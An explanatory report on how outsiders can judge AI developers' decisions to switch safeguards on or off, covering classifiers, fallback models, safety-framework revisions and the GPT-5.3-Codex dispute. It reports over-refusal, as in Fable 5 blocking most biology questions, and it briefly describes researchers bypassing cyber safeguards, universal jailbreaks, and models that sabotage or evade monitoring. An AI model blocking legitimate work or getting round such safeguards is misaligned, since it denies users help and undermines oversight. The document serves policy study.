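# Whether outsiders can trust AI developers' decisions about when safety features are switched on

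## What is being switched on and off, and what it means to trust the decision

Companies that build large AI models also build safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harm from a model, such as filters that block requests for help with a cyberattack or rules about who may use the model. A company rarely applies every safeguard everywhere. It makes activation decisions, choosing when each safeguard is on, in which products and for which users. Outsiders see the result, usually with the company's explanation, and have to judge from that whether the choice was sound.

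Two products from June 2026 show how much can depend on such a choice. On June 9 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of tests, risks and safeguards for the release, the two have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They also cost the same, but their safeguards differ. When a filter on Fable 5 detects a request about hacking, or about most of biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 customers who defend networks get the full model's answers about hacking.

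ExploitBench measures how far a model can get through 16 steps in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 steps and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same test. Since flagged work normally goes to Opus 4.8, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives the public no more hacking help than Opus 4.8 did. The decision to activate these safeguards determines whether users get help closer to Mythos 5's level or Opus 4.8's.

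### Six kinds of safeguard

Safeguards differ in what it takes to switch them, and in whether anybody outside would notice.

| Safeguard | What "on" means | Who controls it | Would a user notice its absence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer has trained the model itself to decline certain requests | The developer, mostly during training | Often, by asking a forbidden question, unless another safeguard blocks it first |
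| Classifier | A separate program reads requests or answers and flags those in a forbidden category | The developer, at any time | Only someone whose requests come near the line |
| Fallback | A flagged request goes to a less capable model | The developer, with some choices left to users and business customers | Yes, if the product names the model that answered |
| Monitoring | Software or staff search the model's use for signs of misuse or bad behavior | The developer, sometimes together with the customer | Hardly ever |
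| Restricted access | Only people or organizations that pass a check can use a model or a feature | The developer, sometimes in consultation with a government | Yes, though not how strict the check is |
| Security for model weights | Encryption, access controls and isolation make the model hard to steal | The developer | No |

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into four categories. The six kinds in the table belong to the two categories that act on a model or on its use. The other two, governance and transparency, include boards, whistleblower channels and incident reports. These affect who makes an activation decision and who hears about it, but a developer cannot turn them on for one user and off for the next.

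Refusal training is the least like a switch because it is built into the model's weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so they share whatever refusals Anthropic trained into them, and the two products differ only in what surrounds the model. To study the model without trained refusals, Anthropic had to make another version, which it calls "helpful-only", and even that version showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small share of biology tasks. Refusals can also differ between users of the same product. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of risky cyber requests when they come from an account that the company rates as higher risk.

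Classifiers are much quicker to change. Fable 5's cyber safeguard works in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic, then passes anything suspicious to a second AI model trained to judge whether to block the conversation. The checks also cover material the user didn't type, such as files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Classifiers can also be set to different strengths. Anthropic sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. OpenAI ran one of its Astra tests with safeguards in "observation-only mode", in which they monitored activity but did not intervene. So outsiders who are told that a classifier was on still don't know how broadly it was set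 to fire or whether it stopped anything.

Outsiders have a harder time seeing changes to monitoring. At the June launch, Anthropic required all traffic on models of this class to be stored for 30 days so it could look for attacks spread over many requests. By November, under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, eligible business customers could use the newest Fable model without storage until Anthropic finished a system to run the checks inside the customer's own infrastructure. Other users of Fable 5.2 could not tell which customers those were.

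Everything else in the table depends on the weights not being stolen. A thief who copies them gets the model without its classifiers, monitoring or access rules. Anthropic says in the system card that a determined and well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

### Five settings

Anyone who says a safeguard is on needs to say where it is on. The settings that matter are the public app, the programming interface, access for vetted customers, internal deployment and testing.

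When a Claude user's request triggers a Fable classifier in the public app, the user normally sees a notice, and the answer shows the name of the model that wrote it. The user can turn off automatic switching to a fallback model, but the classifier still blocks the request and the conversation pauses.

Other companies build Claude into their own products through the programming interface, or API. By default, a blocked API request returns no substitute answer, only a refusal code and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The customer's programmers can name up to three fallback models to answer instead, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Their software then receives the notice of the fallback, and they decide what their own users see. In the June 2026 version, once a conversation had fallen back, the API could send later requests straight to the substitute model for about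 an hour without the usual marker, so programmers could detect this only from the model name and the usage record. OpenAI's products also differ by setting. When the monitor on Astra pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may get a chance to review the action, but in the API the task stops.

Vetted customers get some safeguards lifted while others stay on. Anthropic gave network defenders Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off. It planned the reverse for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company had a verification program for each group by September 2026, but the cyber program did not yet include Mythos-class models.

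Internal deployment means use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can also use it. The concern here is less about malicious customers and more about the model taking actions that nobody authorized. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the safeguards the company switched on for its own staff: encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of all work in which the model uses tools, alerts to people who can stop a task, and an alignment test that the model had to pass before internal use. Outsiders cannot directly observe any of these safeguards.

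Developers often switch safeguards off in testing because a test run through a working classifier measures the classifier rather than the model's ability. Someone who saw only Fable 5's results on hacking tasks would think it was no better at them than Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 with safeguards off because its risk assessment concerns the underlying ability and because Mythos customers get that ability. The results also approximate what an attacker would have after stealing the weights or finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. OpenAI likewise runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, to measure one layer of protection at a time. Testing this way can be dangerous, since OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during one cyber evaluation.

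It also makes published scores easy to misread. Anthropic's benchmark table for Fable 5.2 includes results with safeguards on alongside results for other configurations with safeguards off. The results are labeled, but a reader who skips the labels could mistake a score for raw ability for the public product's score, or the reverse.

### Two errors, and who pays for them

A developer can leave a safeguard off or too weak when the danger is real, or it can block harmless work or guard against an ability that the model does not yet have. The first kind of error mostly harms people who have no dealings with the developer, such as the patients of a hospital whose network goes down. The second harms users with legitimate work, who notice at once. A biologist who gets a worse answer will complain, but the future victim of a missed attack has nothing to report yet, so complaints are more likely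 to reveal safeguards that are too strict than ones that are too weak.

Both happened in Fable 5's first summer, though one case is disputed. On June 12, three days after launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that little had gone wrong, since every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. That comparison is a sensible way to check whether a lapse added any danger, but Anthropic chose, ran and reported the test itself. The company then trained a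 new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives reasons that deserve weight. Good and bad uses look alike, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. On August 7 the company announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. For the two months before that, people asking about lab results or symptoms had often received the weaker model's answer so that everyone else could use Fable 5 without the delay.

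Changing a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error, false positives or false negatives, but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce both. Published figures do not always show whether the threshold changed or the classifier improved. In September Anthropic reported around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its programming tool, but it had also begun to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. Part of the drop came from this looser rule and would have occurred even if accuracy had not improved.

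An average trigger rate also doesn't show how many triggers are mistakes or who encounters them. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose the rate were exactly 5% and one session in 10,000 were malicious. Then 500 sessions in 10,000 would trigger a safeguard, and at least 499 of them would be false positives, meaning harmless requests treated as harmful. A toxicologist would encounter these far more often than a novelist. Some users also have to pay for blocked requests. In June Anthropic charged nothing for a request blocked before any output, but it later began charging for such blocks when the biology classifier or either of two others fires, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic says that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories, but a harmless user blocked by one of these classifiers now pays for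 the refusal.

### What trust means here

Trusting an activation decision means relying on it without being able to check all of it. That trust is justified when the evidence supports relying on the decision. The standard account of this kind of reliance is *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, published by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman in 1995. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party, and named ability, integrity and benevolence as the three qualities that make a party worth trusting.

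For a developer, ability means competence at measuring what its model can do and building a classifier that works. Mayer and colleagues tied ability to a particular domain, and the same applies here, because a firm may be excellent at building filters and poor at judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Integrity means honesty, which covers both telling the truth about a safeguard and keeping to the rules that the company has announced. Benevolence concerns motive, or whether the developer cares about the interests of the person relying on it, apart from its own profit. This depends on who that person is, since a company may look after its paying customers very well and give less thought to strangers whom its model could harm.

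A developer can pass on one of these and fail on another. Anthropic's cyber classifiers are good evidence of competence, but Fable 5 launched with a different safeguard, aimed at people building rival frontier models, that limited the model's help without telling the user. The company apologized through Fortune (2026) for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Strong test results could not have settled whether the company was being honest, just as an apology is not evidence of how well a classifier works.

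An assessor therefore needs several kinds of evidence, and gathering them in order saves effort. The assessor must know which condition applied before judging whether it was met, and reading public documents is easier than running tests or inspections.

1. Which rule was in force when the developer made the decision, and has the developer changed it since?
2. Did the facts meet the rule's condition? Often this means asking whether the model had reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards.
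3. What did the developer stand to gain or lose by its choice?
4. Do the safeguard's design, and what the developer told users about it, fit the purpose that the developer gave?
5. Was the safeguard also on where the public cannot look, inside the company and during tests?
6. What evidence is there that the developer did not produce and could not hold back?

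## Finding the rule in force and checking whether it has changed

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it requires at each level of capability or risk. Twelve developers have published one, starting with Anthropic in September 2023, and laws in California and the European Union now impose duties relating to these frameworks. Developers also revise them. Anthropic's reached its ninth version in July 2026, so anyone who judges a 2025 decision by the current version will be using the wrong rule.

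### From a test result to an activation decision

A framework starts from a capability threshold. The one that mattered most for Anthropic in 2025 was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this threshold if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using such weapons. Nobody can test that directly, so the company ran proxy tests, such as tasks in acquiring a virus, and asked outside experts to probe the model. Staff gathered the results in an internal capability report and wrote a second report on whether the planned safeguards were good enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the model needed more protection. If they decided it did, Anthropic had to apply the measures called AI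 Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights.

Every step leaves room for judgment, and a lot depends on what the rule requires when the evidence is unclear. If a rule requires safeguards only once tests have shown that a model is dangerous, they stay off while the testers still disagree. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy instead required the company to make "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the threshold, and to switch the safeguards on if it couldn't. This is called precautionary activation. OpenAI reasoned in a similar way about its Astra model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that the model met the highest cyber threshold in its framework. By September 1, it had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

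### Who decides, and what lets them lower the bar

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has been in its second version since April 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces the changes in its wording up to that version. The DeepMind entries below describe changes introduced in version 3.0, in September 2025.

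| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function", where the text once named three councils |
| Evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months, with test results, safeguards and a judgment of risk against benefit | A report on capabilities and a report on safeguards | Tests against "critical capability levels", and a written argument for safety |
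| Room to lower the bar | Anthropic may depart from the practices in a Risk Report if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes | Models derived from one below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no extra measures | The safety argument "may be updated if deemed necessary", where it once "will be updated" |
| Rivals | Other developers' risks may count in the decision, but the board and a trust must then approve it | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them | The company may weigh its model's added risk relative to competitors' models |

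At all three companies, the people who approve a release work for the company that profits from it. Anthropic adds the most oversight from outside its management. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The Trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

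The clauses about rivals need a close reading because they let a developer weaken a safeguard without any change in the model. Anthropic makes a serious argument for them, which is that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. It also says that this situation "has not yet arisen". But a company has limited knowledge of its rivals' safeguards and an incentive to think poorly of them. If every developer may weaken its safeguards in response to the least careful one, standards can fall across the industry without anyone breaking a rule.

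OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to its clause on adjusting safety requirements. Before adjusting a requirement, OpenAI would confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards on the more protective side. Outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgement, but this is still useful because lowering a safeguard under the clause without announcing it would be a clear breach.

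Anthropic has clauses that work in the opposite direction, in which rivals' conduct can oblige it to wait. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it promises to delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it promises to delay until it matches their safety. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which is a much weaker commitment.

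The framework may also omit part of the rule. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that the text, most of it from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The same announcement introduced a monitoring requirement for training OpenAI's most capable models, which takes about 20% extra computing. An outsider who read only the framework would have missed this requirement.

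### What Anthropic switched on for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the measures it used against misuse and theft. To limit misuse, Anthropic used classifiers that blocked a narrow range of content in real time, at first only about biological weapons. It supplemented them with slower monitoring, paid people who found universal jailbreaks, and had contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic could exempt vetted customers from some of the blocking, but it kept the right to turn the classifiers back on for any of them if it saw misuse. To prevent theft, it limited how much data could leave its systems, controlled which software staff could run, and required two people to authorize sensitive actions.

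Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need the stronger protections, but had improved on some proxy tests for biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to give its next most advanced model those protections, whatever the tests had established by launch. It wanted the measures ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice running them. Opus 4 later did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some of the outside experts reported that it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model launched alongside Opus 4, did not come near the threshold.

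These are good reasons, because tests take longer to settle as a model nears the threshold, and the alternatives were to hold Opus 4 back or release it with weaker protection while testing continued. But Anthropic's own policy called for ASL-3 once the company could no longer argue that the model was safely below the threshold, so the word "precautionary" can make the decision sound more voluntary than it was. The company did act voluntarily earlier, when it prepared the measures without knowing whether it would need them.

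Anthropic also reserved the right to switch the ASL-3 protections off. If it determined that Opus 4 did not cross the threshold, it might "resume operating under ASL-2 protections", the older baseline. That is fair in principle, since a precaution against an uncertain danger can end when the danger turns out not to exist. But Anthropic both bears the cost of the classifiers and decides when they are no longer needed, so a decision to switch them off would deserve at least as much published evidence as the activation. The 2026 policy narrows the option somewhat. Anthropic now says it will maintain protections at least as robust as ASL-3 for models that can give this kind of weapons help.

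Outsiders also need to know how the company interpreted its rule. Anthropic's policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It considered and rejected stricter readings that would have required it to guard against every path or stop every attack. The milder reading is defensible because no filter stops every attack, but Anthropic settled on it in the same document in which it concluded that it had met the requirement.

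The evidence in that report was respectable. Anthropic had challenged outsiders to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the defenses on the first question, four got past them on all eight, and each took at least an estimated 33 hours. But the classifiers that went into the product were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be less robust. Someone who saw only the word "robust" in the policy might have expected more. Loose wording can also lead to open disagreement over whether a company has kept its rule, as it later did with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

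### The security rule that changed eight days earlier

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the launch. It changed a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working under the control of a capable government. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders".

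Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in public the day after the launch. The new category covered any employee with access to "systems that process model weights", which he suspected could be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could defend itself against organized criminals without defending against its own employees, because hackers commonly break into an employee's account and use its access. Most seriously, he asked why Anthropic would change the rule just then if its security had already met the old one, and he thought the company might have been out of compliance before May 14.

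Anthropic had published its reasons with the change, before Greenblatt wrote. For the weapons threshold, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to that than theft. It added that only a "relatively small number" of employees could steal the model. For a separate threshold on automating AI research, it argued that the danger was the AI system itself sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft. Its policy page adds only that the change was "a minor revision" (Anthropic, 2026). Neither that page nor the changelog gives the number of employees covered or the date when Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 might need ASL-3.

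Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument about weapons but found the one about AI research much weaker, since a stolen model could speed up a less careful developer. That disagreement matters less for Opus 4 than for the policy as a whole, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 over concerns about weapons, not AI research.

The suspected non-compliance remains unproven, and Greenblatt himself listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard for a while with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or it might have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after the rule had changed. Late changes can also be justified more generally, because a company often understands a risk best just before it has to act on it. But outsiders can comment on a rule only if they see it before the company applies it. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked,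 but eight days left hardly any time for an objection to have an effect.

### What the 2026 rewrite changed

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2 contained a similar promise to stop training any model that matched or exceeded one needing ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Under both versions, a safeguard was due when the model reached the threshold, whatever other companies were doing.

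Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped the unconditional pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. The two differ most at the higher thresholds. For a model that could stand in for the few specialists able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends in version 3.4 that any developer make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal it. That would probably take security around the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organization RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, work out which specific threats are the most concerning, and share policy recommendations with governments.

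Anthropic has replaced part of what it removed with new duties to publish. In its Risk Reports, it must explain whether it has crossed a threshold, how well its safeguards work and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It must say when it has redacted a report, and an outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge. Anthropic also sets dated goals for better safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes these goals as "not hard commitments", but they can still have an effect. One was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match everyone in its bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished it in October 2026, almost three months early, though it did the comparison itself.

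Crossing a threshold no longer settles what has to happen next. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated AI research, on the basis of "what we expect from future models". Under the 2023 policy, reaching a new level without the safeguards for it would have meant a pause. Under version 3.4, it leads to more reporting and possibly an outside review, with a delay only if one of the conditions about competitors holds. Outsiders can now see more of the company's reasoning, but they have fewer fixed promises to hold it to.

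### How many changes go unannounced

Anthropic announced that it was giving up the unconditional pause, but smaller changes are easier to miss. To count them, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that could still be retrieved, and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strongly the company is bound, what the company will publish, or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who had read only the developer's own account of the revision would know about the change.

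The developers gave some account of the changes for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. Readers could not fully identify 252 of these changes (64%) from the accounts. The developers did not mention 118 of them (30% of the 392) at all. For the other 134, they mentioned only the general area, for instance by saying that they had adjusted how often they would review the framework, without saying that reviews would become less frequent. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions.

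A developer's explanation of a policy revision can be long and still omit changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but Zhu found that it left out 27 of 86 changes. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI listed twelve changes when it replaced its first framework, but didn't mention that a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access had become a discretionary clause. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that changed one of them from progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" to progress "substantially accelerating", with no number.

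Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes. For 70% of weakenings, developers did not fully identify the change, compared with 52% of strengthenings. But the shares they did not mention at all were nearly the same, at 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. The data are therefore better evidence that developers were vague about weakened commitments than that they hid them, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

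The exact figures warrant some caution. Zhu was the only human coder. Claude models did the first pass and the repeat checks, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. Two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but only moderately on whether the developer had announced them. The individual examples are more reliable than the percentages because Zhu published the old and new wording side by side, so anyone can check them.

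Scores for whole frameworks have a different weakness, because each score applies to only one version. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, and the totals ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores help readers see what a framework lacks, such as a stated limit on how much risk is acceptable. But by July 2026 at least six of the twelve developers had issued a new version.

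### Comparing two versions

Anyone with a text-comparison tool can do a small version of Zhu's work for a single decision.

1. Write down the date of the decision. Find the version in force that day and the one before it.
2. Save both files, and look in the Internet Archive for other copies with the same version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without a new label. In one of them Meta had narrowed its framework to models that exceed the most capable existing ones, where it had also covered models that match them.
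3. Collect the documents around the framework, such as compliance policies, roadmaps and announcements. Anthropic's commitments on security audits left its main policy in version 3.0, and a looser form of them sits in a separate compliance document.
4. Compare the texts before reading the developer's summary, which directs attention to what the company thought important. For each commitment, check the same six features that Zhu used.
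5. Match each change to the developer's account, and mark those that it leaves out or describes without saying which way they go.
6. Ask whether the decision would have been allowed under the earlier version.

An assessor who follows the first five steps for Claude Opus 4 will find one security rule that was narrowed, with the change fully marked and explained. No public information answers the sixth step, so the assessor should press the company on it.

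Many changes are ordinary corrections. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that a "doubling" in its AI research threshold meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers, after readers pointed out that the text could mean either. Such an edit makes the rule easier to apply without making it easier for any particular release to pass. Even a real weakening can be reasonable if the developer says plainly what it is giving up. In 2026 Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A reader may think the new rule is worse and still credit Meta for being honest about the change.

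Outsiders should trust a developer less when it changes a rule in a way that makes a pending decision easier, and less still if it leaves the change out of its account. They should also trust it less when it replaces a number or a named decision-maker with a phrase that only the company can interpret, because later breaches then become harder to show. The developer's reason for the change also affects how much trust it deserves. Experts can dispute a claim about risk such as "We now think this attack is unlikely", but a developer that says "we could not meet this in time" is admitting that it weakened the rule to fit its performance.

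Some rule changes give outsiders reasons for both suspicion and trust. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and in the same update it extended the interval to six months. Relaxing a rule just after missing it looks suspicious, but Anthropic reported the lapse itself, and its explanation, that the short interval made teams rush their tests, is plausible. The change alone is weak evidence of bad faith. If Anthropic also missed the longer deadline and extended it again, the explanation would be much harder to accept.

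## Judging whether the condition for a safeguard was met

Even after finding the right version of a rule, a developer and its critics may disagree about what condition the rule sets for a safeguard, or whether the model met it. In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group disagreed about both for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Their dispute is a good example because most of the relevant text is public.

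### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice.

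OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026, explains why this was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had set pass marks on three tests, and it regarded passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High. One test used hacking puzzles of professional difficulty. Another checked whether the model could consistently break into web applications with real flaws. The third, Cyber Range, asked the model to carry out an attack on a simulated network from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and it solved 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

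OpenAI knew that these tests were easier than real attacks, since the simulated networks lacked most of the defenses of a hardened target. The model also solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test run by Irregular, a security firm. OpenAI therefore said that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out, and it switched on the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

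Those safeguards were aimed at malicious users and included refusal training, a monitor that read prompts and answers, and identity checks for people who often used the riskier features. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, said that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment, which the framework also called for. These are meant to catch a model that acts deceptively, sabotages research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI said the framework required those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

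### Two readings of the same rule

OpenAI's framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in its description of the risk, not in its list of required safeguards.

| Passage in the framework | What it contains | Which reading it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required for High cyber capability | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
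| Risk associated with High cyber capability | A model that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could undermine control of all other risks | OpenAI's |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any area | The Midas Project's if taken literally, though it appears under the heading of autonomy |
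| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | Five claims that can show the danger is under control, one of them that the model cannot act autonomously | The Midas Project's |

OpenAI has a reasonable argument based on the purpose of the safeguards. The framework requires a High model to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce "the associated risk", which in this case comes from hacking ability and autonomy together, so without autonomy the safeguards would have little to do. A literal reading of the autonomy entry would also have required a misalignment report for every model that OpenAI had treated as High in biology, starting with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In the system card, OpenAI described its work on internal risks as still maturing, which suggests that it had never read the entry that way.

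The Midas Project's reading still fits the text better. Anyone checking OpenAI's duties would look in the list of required safeguards. The drafters wrote one condition there, "large-scale internal deployment", and could have added a second about autonomy. The appendix counts even more strongly against OpenAI's reading. It allows the company to meet the requirement by showing, with tests of long-range autonomy, that the model cannot act on its own. If the requirement applied only to autonomous models, no model could meet it that way, and the option would be pointless.

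On OpenAI's reading, a model without autonomy needs no misalignment safeguards and no report on them. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still have relied on the lack of autonomy, but it would have had to make that case in a Safeguards Report, setting out its evidence and the remaining risk, for its internal Safety Advisory Group to assess. OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its Codex coding tool through its standard setups, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

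The timing counts against OpenAI too. It published its intended meaning on the day it announced the model, almost ten months after the framework, and wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It could have published the clarification before the release that depended on it, though this was the first time it had applied the High cyber rule, and companies do find gaps in a rule when they first apply it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

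### Was long-range autonomy really absent?

If OpenAI's reading is correct, then it matters whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack, including any deception the attack requires.

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it lacked both "robust evaluations" and a threshold for long-range autonomy, and that it had relied on proxy tests. The only one it named was TerminalBench, which gives a model tasks to complete through a computer's command line. A model that fails at short technical tasks is unlikely to manage a long attack, so a low score would be some reassurance, but a high score would leave the question open. OpenAI didn't publish the model's TerminalBench score in the card, or the score at which it would have decided that the model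 was too autonomous, so readers can't tell whether the result was reassuring.

A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. Expert judgment is appropriate where tests are poor, and the framework provides for it. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can make decisions without the group. The company also did not publish what the experts looked at or whether any disagreed.

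The system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making meaningful progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found the model better at sabotage than earlier models, and warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of this kind. The Midas Project added that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

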